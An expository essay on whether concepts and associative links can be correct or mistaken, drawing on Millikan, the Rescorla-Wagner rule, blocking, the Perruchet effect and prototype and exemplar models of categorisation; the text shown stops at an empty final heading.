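# Whether mental representations are records of association or can be correct or mistaken

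## What it means for a mental representation to be right or wrong

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and that a thinker uses on that basis. Perceptions, memories and beliefs are the standard examples. These states can be right or wrong about the world, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes them so. Much of the disagreement concerns concepts, the elements that make up thoughts. On one view, a person's concept of cats is a record of features she has experienced together, such as fur, whiskers and a certain way of moving. On the other, whether the concept is correct depends on what cats are actually like, so the record could be wrong about them.

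The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox at dusk and takes it for a cat. Most people would call this a mistake, but it is harder to say why. Cats usually cause this thought in Joan and this time a fox did, yet an unusual cause does not by itself make a response mistaken. If Joan is allergic to cats and the fox happens to make her sneeze, nobody would call the sneeze mistaken, though its cause is also unusual.

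Suppose Joan sees a fox and thinks it is a cat. Her thought is correct only if the animal is a cat, whereas a sneeze has no such condition. The condition must exclude foxes, or her thought would be correct. To be mistaken, she must also apply the thought to the animal in front of her. If the fox only reminded her of cats, as an old collar on the path might, she would not be mistaken.

### Content and correctness

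The content of Joan's state is what it is about, in this case that a cat is there. The state's correctness condition is how the world must be for the state to be right. A thinker misrepresents the world when they are in such a state and the world does not meet that condition.

Joan's concept of a cat is one part of this thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as elements that thinkers can recombine, so Joan uses the same concept when she thinks that cats eat fish or that there is no cat in the shed. The concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. If the ordinary verdict on Joan is correct, the extension includes every cat, even those she will never meet, and no foxes. A concept on its own is neither true nor false, but Joan makes a mistake when she applies hers to something outside its extension.

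Some states have content without being true or false. If Joan hopes that the neighbour's cat will visit and it doesn't, her hope is unsatisfied but not mistaken. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Nicholas Shea (2013) contrasts beliefs, which are correct when the world already matches their content, with instructions and desires, which succeed when the world changes to match theirs. Questions about mistakes concern states like beliefs.

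Whether Joan's thought is true depends on both its content and which animal is in the garden. The table covers three contents that her state might have and three animals that might be there.

| Content of Joan's state | The animal is a cat | The animal is a small fox | The animal is a rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is there | true | false | false |
| A cat or a small fox is there | true | true | false |
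| A small animal is there | true | true | true |

The verdict depends on both the animal and the content. It can change along a row, where only the animal varies, and it changes down the middle column, where the animal is always a fox and only the content varies. Examining the fox is therefore not enough to show that Joan was mistaken. One also has to know that her state has the content in the first row, and nothing in the garden determines whether it does.

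Many philosophers think that a state that could not be wrong would not be a representation. Their reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. If it were never false, nothing would make it a belief about sunshine in particular. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, likewise describes a robust notion of representation, which she attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, as one that allows for misrepresentation.

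### Why any content, and why this content

A theory of content must therefore explain two things. The first is why Joan's state has content when her sneeze has none, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the representational status question. The second is why the state's content is that a cat is there, rather than something in the lower rows of the table. This content-determination question has received more attention.

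An answer to one question may not answer the other. Joan's state guides what she does, since it leads her to go to the back door to let the animal in. That may be a good reason to call the state a representation and treat it differently from a sneeze, but it fits all three rows of the table equally well. Correlation with cats doesn't separate the state from a sneeze, because someone with a bad enough allergy also tends to sneeze when cats are about. Correlation does not obviously pick out the right content either. Shea gives the case of an inner state that roughly correlates with predators and correlates more tightly with a pattern of shadow on the retina, though predators are the more plausible content. Joan's state likewise probably correlates more closely with certain patterns of light in her eye than with cats.

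Talking about content helps explain why an action failed. Joan opened the door to let a cat in, and the animal bolted because it was a fox. To explain the failure as the result of her mistaking a fox for a cat, we have to mention what her mental state was about. Shea accepts that a physiologist could in principle trace the whole chain from the light on Joan's retina to her hand on the door without mentioning cats. But he replies that this description would be equally true of Joan in any surroundings, so it leaves out how her inner workings connect with the things she is dealing with.

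*Mental Content* (Schulte 2023) surveys theories that trace the content of mental states to causes, the information a state carries, biological functions, a structural match between mind and world, conscious experience, or the practice of interpreting creatures as having beliefs. It also covers writers who doubt that content exists, or that it explains anything if it does.

### The record and the world

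In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Edouard Machery defines a concept as a record. He thinks cognitive scientists use "a concept of cats" to mean a body of information about cats that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default when sorting things, reasoning or understanding speech. Some of these bodies of information are prototypes, which consist of statistical knowledge about the features that are typical of a kind or help distinguish it from other kinds.

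Machery does not claim that the record determines which things are cats for Joan, but that view has a good deal in its favour. Joan seems to use the record whenever she picks out cats, predicts what they will do or follows what other people tell her about them. It is also something she actually has, whereas most of the world's cats have never had any effect on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) notes that the old view of concepts as definitions was attractive because the same components explained how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it covers. A theory of prototypes can explain all three just as simply, without the definitions. On this theory, an animal falls under Joan's concept if it has enough of the features on record.

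This position does allow for Joan's mistake at dusk. Her record presumably includes facts about cats' muzzles and tails that she could not check in poor light. In daylight she would find that the fox does not match her record, so she was wrong by that record's standard.

The two positions have different consequences when the record itself is inaccurate. Suppose that Joan learned about cats from the ones in her house, but has always counted the occasional small fox in the garden as a cat too. Her record now includes pointed muzzles and thick tails, so a fox fits it even in clear daylight. If the record determines what her concept covers, her thought that the fox is a cat is true, and so were all the earlier ones. If the correctness of her thought depends instead on whether the animal really is a cat, she has been wrong about foxes for years, and she could not have discovered this by checking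 her own memory.

In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, Ruth Millikan (1998) defends the view that mental representations can be correct or mistaken. Two-year-olds often call lions and tigers "kitty", and some researchers infer that their category is wider than an adult's. Millikan asks how anyone knows that the children don't think of lions as kitties grown big. With more experience, they may change their minds about how to recognise cats rather than about what "cat" means. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home clean-shaven one evening, and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert. It hardly follows that "Uncle Albert" was, for her, also a name for her father. Millikan compares such a child to someone halfway through learning to ride a bicycle, who has partly learned that skill rather than learned a different one.

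The "kitty" case does not prove her point, because a child who calls a lion "kitty" might be misapplying the adult concept or correctly applying a broader one that the child will later give up. The word alone is not evidence for either reading. But that ambiguity is already a problem for anyone who wants to infer the concept's extension from the child's behaviour. The Uncle Albert case is stronger, because hardly anyone would say that the name covered two men.

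Georges Rey (2009), in *Doing Without Concepts*, a review of Machery's book of that title, argues that a concept can't be a record of associations, because people's records differ and each person's changes over time. If the record were the concept, Joan and a neighbour with different experience of cats would have different concepts, and when one said "cat" and the other said "not a cat", they might both be right. Rey thinks that concepts have to stay the same while beliefs vary, or there would be no point in arguing. Many people's prototype of a doctor may be a man in a white coat, but they can still conceive of a young woman doctor in a dark one, and evidence can change their view of what doctors are like. Those who share his view hold that relations to the outside world keep a concept the same, but Rey admits that he finds no existing account of those relations satisfactory.

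### What Joan stores and what her concept covers

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The first is that what Joan remembers about cats is a body of information, much of it statistical. The second is that her concept of a cat applies to whatever fits that information. The first claim does not entail the second, which philosophers call descriptivism and Millikan calls "descriptionism".

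Millikan (2014), in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, uses the word "conception" for a person's ways of identifying a thing, together with her expectations about which of its features will carry over from one encounter to the next. Conceptions differ from person to person, and those of two competent speakers may not overlap at all. She thinks that psychologists have mostly been studying conceptions and are right to do so. But she rejects the idea that a conception determines the extension, whether it consists of descriptions in words or unspoken abilities to recognise things. An infant may recognise her mother by smell, but her thought is of her mother, not of whatever has that smell.

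The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also distinguishes how people sort things from what their concepts refer to. Researchers once hoped that a single structure, such as a definition, would explain both. Experiments instead revealed many kinds of stored information, which people use differently on different occasions, and it became clear that none of it fixes reference in any straightforward way. On this account, a person who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is wrong about arthritis, rather than having a correct concept of some other complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that concepts may have the structure of prototypes even if that structure does not help determine what they refer to.

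Machery draws a similar distinction, holding that psychologists want to explain how people sort and infer, while philosophers want to know what enables a person to have beliefs about cats in the first place. On this view, prototype theorists are silent on the philosophers' question. Rey objects that this is too neat, since many psychologists have presented their findings as refuting a philosophical theory of concepts. Machery can be right about what the experiments support, and Rey about what some experimenters have claimed they show. Either way, evidence that Joan stores statistics about cats is not evidence that her concept applies to whatever matches the statistics. Those who deny descriptivism still have to explain what fixes a concept's extension. To explain this, Millikan appeals to the biological function of the mechanisms that form concepts.

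### True, useful and reliable

Joan's thought can also be good or bad in ways that don't depend on its truth. It is true if the world meets its correctness condition, and useful if it helps her do something she needs to do. It is reliable, in the sense used in Angela Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), if Joan would respond in the same way in the same circumstances, even if that response is usually wrong. Mendelovici borrows this distinction from statistics, where a test can give the same person the same score every time and still fail to measure what it is meant to.

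Whether a mental representation is true is a separate question from whether it is reliable or useful. Suppose Joan shuts her hens in whenever she thinks a cat is nearby. A fox comes every evening, and each time she mistakes it for a cat. Her thought is a reliable response to the fox and it saves the hens, but it is false. A true thought may be of no use to her, such as the thought that a cat is asleep two streets away. She might also correctly recognise a cat tonight but fail to recognise one in the same light tomorrow, in which case tonight's thought would be true but not reliable.

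Joan is only occasionally wrong, since she usually applies her representation of cats to cats. Mendelovici considers representations that are wrong nearly every time anyone applies them. Her main example is colour. She argues that objects might not have the colours people see in them. A driver could still find her car in a car park by looking for the red one, because she would misrepresent it as red in the same way each time. Mendelovici's argument requires only that a theory of content should not rule out this possibility. She objects that several leading theories come close to doing so. If a state's content is whatever it corresponds to in the conditions where it helps its owner survive, then the state cannot be false in those conditions, so it cannot be a consistent and useful misrepresentation there.

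## How associations form, and why a link is not yet a claim

An association, or link, is a connection of some strength between two ideas, so that activating one tends to activate the other. If Joan has often heard the cat flap just before the cat walked in, the sound of the flap may make her think of the cat. Theories that explain much or all of mental life this way are called associationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, these theories share the view that a person connects ideas because of what she happens to have experienced, not because she has a reason to connect them.

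In the eighteenth century, David Hume proposed that ideas are copies of earlier perceptions, and that two ideas tend to occur together if the perceptions they copy resemble each other, occur close together, or stand as cause and effect. Early in the twentieth century, Ivan Pavlov studied such learning in experiments with dogs. He repeatedly paired the sound of a bell with meat powder, which makes dogs salivate without any training, until they salivated at the bell alone. Edward Thorndike extended the idea to behaviour that animals do not perform by instinct. He shut cats in boxes that opened when they lifted a lever, and concluded that an animal is more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if it found the result satisfying.

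Associationism can be a theory of four different things. As a theory of learning, it holds that experiencing two things together connects our ideas of them. As a theory of thinking, it holds that one thought follows another because of such connections, as when noticing that a café is cold leads someone to think about Idaho. As a theory of mental structure, it holds that the learner stores a bare connection, like the one between salt and pepper, that isn't based on any rule or statement. As a theory of implementation, it holds that the underlying machinery is a network of connected units.

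One can accept some of these theories and reject the others. A child whose father always cooks when he gets home may learn this from repeated pairings, but she could store it as the thought that if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon. That thought is a claim, with a structured content that is true or false. A network of connected units can also run a program that operates on claims. So evidence that people learn from pairings, or that brains are networks, does not show that people store only links. Whether a stored record can be mistaken depends mainly on its structure.

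### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The best-known account of how links gain and lose strength comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. Their rule gives the change in a link after one trial, in which an animal meets one or more cues (such as a tone) and then does or doesn't meet an outcome (such as food):

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the strength of the link between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on this trial.
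- α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how noticeable the cue is.
- β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome.
- λ is the greatest total strength that the outcome can support. Here it is 1 if the food comes and 0 if it does not.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The part in brackets is the gap between what happened and what the cues together led the animal to expect. A large gap changes the link a lot, and when there is no gap the animal learns nothing. Suppose αβ is 0.3 and a dog hears a tone three times before food, then once without food.

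| Trial | V before | Gap (λ − V) | Change (0.3 × gap) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tone, then food | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2. Tone, then food | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3. Tone, then food | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |
| 4. Tone alone | 0.657 | −0.657 | −0.197 | 0.460 |

Each pairing of the tone with food closes 30 per cent of the gap between the link's strength, V, and its maximum of 1, so after n pairings V is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Each tone without food reduces V by 30 per cent.

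The rule adds up the strengths of all the cues present, so it explains a finding called blocking. If an animal has already learned that one cue precedes an outcome, it learns little about a new cue that appears alongside the old one. Leon Kamin (1967) investigated blocking in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, using warning signals before an unpleasant event. According to Pearce and Hall (1980), Kamin's explanation was that an outcome no longer produces learning when a cue already fully linked to it is present.

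The rule lets us calculate this effect. Suppose a light has come before food ten times, so its V is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.972. On the next trial the dog sees the light and hears a tone together, and food follows. The gap is only 0.028, so the tone gains 0.3 × 0.028, or about 0.008. On later trials the light and the tone share what remains of the gap, and the tone's strength never rises above about 0.014. If the light had also been new, both cues would have started at zero and climbed towards 0.5. The tone comes before food every time in both cases, but the dog forms almost no link between the tone and food when the light was trained first.

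Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications of the rule to how people form categories, judge correlations and even see colour aftereffects. But the rule is wrong in some respects. It implies that animals learn gradually, but when the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues examined animals one by one, they found that each tended to learn abruptly, and that the smooth curve in group results came from averaging over animals that started learning at different times.

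The rule also doesn't account for everything that people learn from sequences of images. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, a 2024 study of such learning, found no blocking of the kind just described but did find a reversed version. After people learned that A and B together came before X, and then that A alone did, the link between B and X weakened. The original rule changes only the links of cues that are present, so it cannot explain why B's link weakened while B was absent.

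### Three relations with the same strength

The rule depends on which events occur and how strong the existing links are, not on why the events occur together. Suppose three dogs each hear a tone before food three times, but the tone and the food are related differently in each kennel.

| How the tone and food are related | V after three pairings | Would food come if the dog sounded the tone? | What a tone without food would mean |
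|---|---|---|---|
| The sound of the tone triggers the food hatch | 0.657 | Yes | The trigger has failed |
| A keeper sounds the tone to signal that food is coming | 0.657 | No | The keeper gave a false signal |
| One motor opens the hatch and also makes the tone | 0.657 | No | The hatch has jammed |

All three dogs store the same V, and a tone without food would reduce it to 0.460 in each dog. But learning to sound the tone would be worthwhile in only one of the kennels, and a dog using only V could not tell whether it was in that kennel.

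*Associative Learning as Higher Order Cognition*, by Jan De Houwer, Sean Hughes and Dermot Barnes-Holmes (2015), gives a medical version of this problem. Suppose doctors find a substance more often in the blood of cancer patients than in the blood of healthy people. The substance might cause cancer, or cancer might produce the substance. The correlation is the same either way, but filtering the blood could cure the disease only if the substance is the cause. A doctor needs something more to tell which is true, such as evidence of which came first or prior knowledge of the disease.

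### Why a link is neither true nor false

Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, argue that people learn from pairings by reasoning their way to propositions about how events are related, rather than by forming links automatically. They think unconscious processes of memory and perception help with this reasoning. On this view, a person who receives a shock after a tone starts to fear the tone because she has concluded that it predicts the shock.

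One argument for this view is that a link passes activation from one idea to another without specifying how the things themselves are related. The thoughts "I am good" and "I want to be good" both connect the idea of oneself with the idea of being good, but the second can be true when the first is false. If someone has stored only a link between the two ideas, nothing about the link makes it one of these thoughts rather than the other, so it cannot be true or false in the way that they can.

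The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the ideas of green and toucan. If someone has a link between these ideas, one tends to bring up the other in her mind. But if she thinks a certain toucan is green, she attributes a colour to the bird, and she is wrong if the bird is not that colour. If seeing a lawn merely makes her think of toucans, she has not made a mistake about the lawn.

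Links and claims also lead from one thought to another in different ways. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, describe an inference as a step that depends on the structure of thoughts. From "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the game is off", a person can infer that the game is off. She can apply the same rule to thoughts about wax apples, or to an odd conditional such as "if there's a 3 then there's an 8". An associative step depends instead on which ideas she has connected. Someone may go from "salt" to "pepper" but have no similar step to make from "sugar".

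Associationists hold that links are symmetrical, so salt should bring pepper to mind as readily as pepper brings salt. This holds only if other things are equal. People who have always heard "salt and pepper" in that order will find one direction easier, and "toucan" may bring green to mind faster than "green" brings toucans, because green has so many other links. Reversing a link may change its speed or strength, whereas reversing "every cat is an animal" to "every animal is a cat" changes what the sentence means.

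This argument applies to single links and does not show that a system of links could never hold a claim. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009), a reply to Mitchell and colleagues, suggests that reasoning needs some underlying basis and that a network of links could plausibly provide it. McLaren, McAndrew and colleagues similarly hold that associative processes are the building blocks of propositional thought, and that people usually have to suppress simple associative learning to follow rules. De Houwer and colleagues accept that someone might build a link-based model that represents how things are related, but they say it would then count as propositional. So finding that a brain or a language model consists of weighted connections does not settle whether it holds claims.

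### What people believe about the cues

If people learned from pairings only by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, what an experimenter told them about the cues should make no difference. Blocking was long important evidence for the link theory, and when Dickinson and colleagues found it in human judgements in 1984, they took it as a sign that people form links as other animals do. But people could also reach the same result by reasoning. Suppose someone sees an illness follow food A, and then sees it follow A and X together, no worse and no more often than before. If she assumes that two causes would have more effect than one, she can conclude that X is not a cause.

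Waldmann and Holyoak tested this explanation in 1992. They told some participants that the cues might be causes of the outcome, and others that the cues might be effects of it, like substances that a disease releases into the blood. People who think of A and X as effects have no reason to dismiss X, since a disease can have two effects. Blocking was weaker in the group told about effects, as the reasoning account predicts, though De Houwer and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by López, Cobos and Caño as evidence against that account.

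Beckers and colleagues changed a different belief in 2005. Before the blocking trials, they showed people that two other cues, C and D, each produced the outcome, but produced no more of it together than either did alone. This gave participants reason to doubt that causes add up, and blocking of X was much weaker. In 2006 the researchers found the same pattern in rats, which suggests that something like causal reasoning may not be unique to people.

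The rat experiment can be explained in other ways, because the extra trials with C and D could have affected the animals' links as well as their reasoning. Later link-based models have reproduced the result, although De Houwer and colleagues regard them only as proof that such an explanation is possible. Waldmann and Holyoak's result is harder to explain by links, because the cues were described differently and the rule has no term for how cues are described.

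Information about relations also affects what people like. People tend to like a stranger more after repeatedly seeing the stranger with their friend. A link between the stranger and something pleasant would explain this. But two people may also appear together because they are opponents. De Houwer and colleagues argue that in this case, pairing a stranger with someone likeable could make people dislike the stranger, and they cite a 2011 study by Fiedler and Unkelbach in support.

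Mann and Ferguson found in 2015 that a single piece of information could reverse an attitude. Their participants read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it. They then learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, and their opinion of him changed at once from negative to positive. The researchers measured this change with an indirect test, a kind that psychologists had generally thought detected associative links. Learning why the man was in the building was enough to change the participants' opinion, without a long series of pleasant experiences with him to cancel out the unpleasant one.

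A more recent paper, *Long-term contingency learning depends on contingency awareness*, tested whether people have to notice a pairing to learn it. In the experiment, 110 participants sorted words by colour while certain words tended to appear in certain colours. The pairings alternated between two sets from block to block, and the researchers analysed only the first appearance of each word in a block, so memory of the last few trials could not explain the result. The pairings had a lasting effect on performance, but the effect depended on whether participants were aware of them. An automatic process that forms links would not obviously need such awareness.

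### The Perruchet effect

The most discussed evidence on the other side comes from Pierre Perruchet's *A Pitfall for the Expectancy Theory of Human Eyelid Conditioning* (1985). After ten practice trials, he played 156 tones to each of sixteen students. On half the trials, a puff of air hit the student's left eye about a second after the tone began. Trials with and without a puff came in an irregular order, with up to four of the same kind in a row. Before each tone, the students rated on a seven-level scale how strongly they expected a puff, and Perruchet recorded whether they blinked after hearing the tone but before the puff was due.

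Under these conditions, a link and a conscious expectation should move in opposite directions. If V starts at 0.5 and αβ is 0.3, four tones with puffs raise V to 0.88, and four tones without puffs lower it to 0.12. But people are prone to the gambler's fallacy, so after several puffs they tend to expect a tone without one.

Both predictions were broadly right. The longer the preceding run of puffs, the more often the students blinked and the less they expected another puff. After runs of tones alone, they blinked less and expected a puff more. The linear trend was significant for both blinks (p < 0.05) and expectations (p < 0.001). However, after a single trial of either kind, the students tended to expect a repetition. If conscious expectation had produced the blinks, the two trends should have gone in the same direction.

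The puffs might have made the students more inclined to blink even if the students didn't connect them with the tone. Perruchet therefore ran a second experiment with 28 students, half of whom never received a tone and a puff together. Previous runs significantly affected blinking only among the students who received the pairings. But these students did not blink significantly more overall than the others, which makes it less certain that they had learned the association.

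A version with reaction times turned out to be weaker evidence. In *Dissociating the effects of automatic activation and explicit expectancy on reaction times* (Perruchet, Cleeremans and Destrebecqz, 2006), participants heard a tone on every trial and had to press a button if a square appeared, which happened half the time. They responded fastest when they least expected the square. Mitchell and colleagues later showed that this trend depended on how recently the square had appeared, not on its pairing with the tone. Having just pressed the button may simply make it easier to press again.

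Weidemann, McAndrew and colleagues, in *Evidence for multiple processes contributing to the Perruchet effect*, tested whether blinking has a similar explanation. In their three experiments, one cue always preceded a puff of air and another never did. When people can easily tell such cues apart, the first cue's link to the puff should soon settle at a high value and the second's at a low one, so recent runs should have little effect. Recent puffs still made people blink more. In the third experiment, they blinked on 56.2 per cent of trials after runs with puffs and 50.3 per cent after runs without them, and the length of the run made no significant difference.

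These results suggest that a recent puff makes the next blink easier regardless of the strength of the link. But data from ten earlier groups, which used Perruchet's original arrangement with a single cue, do show an effect of run length, as we would expect if a link gradually strengthened. Weidemann and colleagues conclude that both processes may contribute. Perruchet suggested that what grows stronger might be a short-lived memory of the exact interval between tone and puff, which need not be a mechanical link.

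The experiment also illustrates the difference between a response and a claim. Perruchet told his students that puffs followed half the tones, at random. If a student still thought a puff was due because there hadn't been one for a while, her thought conflicted with what he had said and could be false. If she blinked and no puff came, the blink was wasted, but like Joan's sneeze, it could not be true or false.

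### What can change a link

Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn's work suggests that we can also tell links from claims by what changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of weakening a link. In extinction, the learner meets the cue without the outcome, as when a dog hears a tone but gets no food. In counterconditioning, which applies to links with good or bad feelings, the learner meets the cue together with the opposite feeling. Giving someone reasons does not weaken a link. An offer of $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper will not help a person do so. If she has been sick after eating a piece of fish, the smell may still make her feel ill after she learns that someone had poisoned it and that the fish itself was harmless.

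A belief should respond differently. If she believed that this kind of fish made people sick, learning about the poison would give her a reason to drop that belief without eating the fish again. This is why Mann and Ferguson's story about the fire is relevant. Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that such indirectly measured attitudes respond to logic and evidence in ways that links should not, for instance when two negatives cancel out, and concluded that they have the structure of propositions.

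The test is better at ruling links out than at finding them. If an attitude changes as soon as someone learns a new fact, on this account it is not just a link. But an attitude that resists the facts might still be a claim. De Houwer and colleagues point out that a person can automatically recall a proposition she no longer accepts, and that it can still influence what she does. The woman who feels ill at the smell of fish might be recalling an old belief. The test also risks being circular. If a link is by definition something that evidence cannot change, no experiment could show evidence changing one, and we could only find out whether people have any links.

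Fears that seem to have gone after extinction sometimes return, so the learner may keep the original link and add new ones that compete with it. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, a link that falls to zero leaves nothing that could return.

### Whether a link can be wrong after all

A defender of links might reply that links also have a standard of correctness. Perhaps a link between tone and food means that food tends to follow the tone to a certain degree, not that the tone causes the food. If food really follows the tone half the time but the dog happens to hear four pairings in a row, V may rise to 0.88. That seems too high, and if V can be too high, it can be wrong. This is a natural way to think about conditioning, which the textbook chapter *Learning to predict* treats as a way animals learn to predict rewards and punishments.

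The reply does meet the argument from "I am good" and "I want to be good", which showed that a link cannot have either of those contents but left open whether it might have a vaguer one, such as that two things go together. However, it is hard to say what V is supposed to match. In the blocking example, food followed the tone every time, yet V for the tone stayed below 0.014. If V measures how often food follows the tone, that value is almost as wrong as it could be. If V measures how much the tone adds to what the light already predicts, the value is about right. The dog's learning worked in the same way on either reading, and the value itself does not show which reading is correct. The same difficulty arose with Joan and the fox, where one had to know the content of her state before one could say that she was mistaken.

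Many psychologists call the gap in the rule, λ − ΣV, a prediction error, and the animal itself uses it to adjust the link. But the gap compares V with the outcome of a single trial, so a mismatch between V and the real frequency may still be something that only an observer notices. Suppose again that food follows the tone half the time, and that V is exactly 0.5. The gap is then 0.5 when food comes and −0.5 when it doesn't. The rule produces an error on every trial even though V matches the real frequency, and the next adjustment will make the match worse.

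So the gap affects what the dog learns, but it does not measure how far V is from the true contingency. An observer who knows the contingency can compare it with V and call the difference an error. For the link itself to be in error, there must be a reason why V ought to match that contingency and not something else it also roughly matches. The rule describes how V changes but does not give that reason. The purpose of the learning mechanism might, if animals inherited it because links that matched the contingency helped their ancestors find food.

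## Concepts as stored records of features

A link between a tone and food is about the simplest record a mind could keep. Joan's record of cats is much larger, and psychologists disagree about what it contains and how she uses it to decide whether an animal is a cat.

### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

On the oldest account, the record is a definition, a list of features that every member of the category has and that together rule out everything else, as "unmarried" and "man" do for bachelors. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, point out that this account implies every member is an equally good example. But people find some members more typical than others. For instance, a cow may seem a better example of a mammal than a whale.

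In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for common features in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose twenty members of each category; the furniture ranged from chairs to telephones. They asked 400 students to list the features of six items each, with a minute and a half per item, so that twenty students described each item. In four of the categories, only one feature applied to all twenty members, and in the other two no feature did. Three of those four features also applied to many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

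The researchers then gave each feature a weight equal to the number of members that had it, and scored each member by adding up the weights of its features. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings correlated closely, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would be a perfect match. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people insist that all members of a category share many features, even when they can't name any, probably because they are thinking of the typical members.

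These results fit the idea that people store a prototype (a list of weighted features) and accept as a member of the category anything that scores highly enough. But Rosch and Mervis presented their finding as a description of how categories are structured, not of how people mentally sort things into them. People might produce the same pattern without storing any weights.

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people do just that. On their theory, Joan remembers particular cats, or exemplars, and compares each new animal with them. One finding seemed to count against this. People who have learned to sort patterns into groups can classify a group's average pattern about as quickly and accurately as the ones they practised on, even though they have never seen it. That suggests they have stored an average. But an average pattern also resembles many of the stored examples, so exemplars could explain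 the result too. The theory measures the similarity of two things, x and y, by multiplying:

S(x, y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each feature has its own s, which is 1 if x and y match on that feature and some lower number, down to 0, if they differ. The probability that Joan calls an animal a cat is its total similarity to the cats she remembers, divided by its total similarity to all the animals she remembers.

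Multiplying lets one large difference outweigh many matches. A shop mannequin looks like a person in most ways, but nobody counts it as one, because it is not alive. Multiplying also makes one close match count for more than two moderate ones. Suppose that s is 0.2 for every difference. An item that differs from one stored example in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008, or 0.208. An item that differs from both in two features has a total of only 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08, although each item has four differences in all. In four experiments with geometric shapes and drawings of faces, this rule predicted people's answers better than theories that add features up. *Exemplar-Based Accounts* derives the rule from two more general assumptions, that differences on separate features add up to a psychological distance and that similarity falls exponentially as this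 distance grows.

### How a fox can pass

Suppose Joan's record comes from ten animals, and she weights their features as Rosch and Mervis did. In one version, all ten are cats. In the other, eight are cats and two are small foxes that she has always counted as cats. In both versions, she accepts anything that scores at least 32.

| | Weight after ten cats | Weight after eight cats and two foxes |
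|---|---|---|
| Fur | 10 | 10 |
| Triangular ears | 10 | 10 |
| Size of a cat | 10 | 10 |
| Short muzzle | 10 | 8 |
| Thin tail | 10 | 8 |
| Pointed muzzle | 0 | 2 |
| Thick tail | 0 | 2 |
| **Score of a new cat** | 50 | 46 |
| **Score of a new small fox** | 30 | 34 |
| **Score of a rabbit** | 30 | 28 |

The new fox fails in the first version and passes in the second, in full daylight and with the same threshold.

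Exemplars lead to much the same result. Suppose Joan also remembers ten cat-sized dogs with drooping ears, pointed muzzles and thick tails, and that s is again 0.2 for each difference. The new fox differs from each dog in one feature and from each cat in two. If she remembers ten real cats, the probability that she calls the fox a cat is 0.4/2.4, or about 17 per cent. If two of the ten animals she remembers as cats were foxes, it is 2.32/4.32, or about 54 per cent.

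These figures are fine as predictions of what Joan will do, since people who have misclassified foxes before will probably do it again. But there is a problem if her concept of a cat applies to whatever she would accept as a cat after a good look. It would then apply to the new fox and the first two, so calling foxes cats often enough would make her right to call them cats.

### The mistakes that remain

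A descriptivist can still allow for several kinds of error. If Joan learned only from real cats, she is mistaken at dusk, because a better look would show that the fox scores only 30. She can make the same kind of mistake through haste, or call something a cat tonight that she would reject on any other night. She can also have false beliefs about the animals in her category. If it includes foxes, for example, she is wrong to think that every animal in it purrs.

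In the first three cases, Joan departs from her own way of sorting, so she must have a settled one. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which thirty students judged 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students were consistent about clear cases, but on less typical pairs, such as bookends and furniture, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. If a student counts bookends as furniture in one session and not in the next, her record may not show which answer was the mistake. Perhaps neither was, since "furniture" may have no sharp boundary. But it is harder to believe that whether a fox is a cat depends on how consistently Joan sorts foxes.

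Descriptivism rules out the possibility that Joan is systematically wrong about which animals are cats. If a vet told her that the animal in the garden was a fox, she would probably say that she had been wrong all along. On the descriptivist view, she was right and has now replaced her concept with a narrower one.

Experiments on learning often judge learners by a standard they did not set. Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, taught beginners to sort pictures of rocks into scientifically defined categories and then tested whether they sorted correctly. A beginner who had settled on her own way of dividing up the rocks would still get answers wrong. A descriptivist can reply that she was wrong only about the geologists' categories, and that her own concepts were different. This reply is consistent, but it is an odd way to describe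 someone who was trying to learn what kinds of rock there are.

### Millikan's diagnosis

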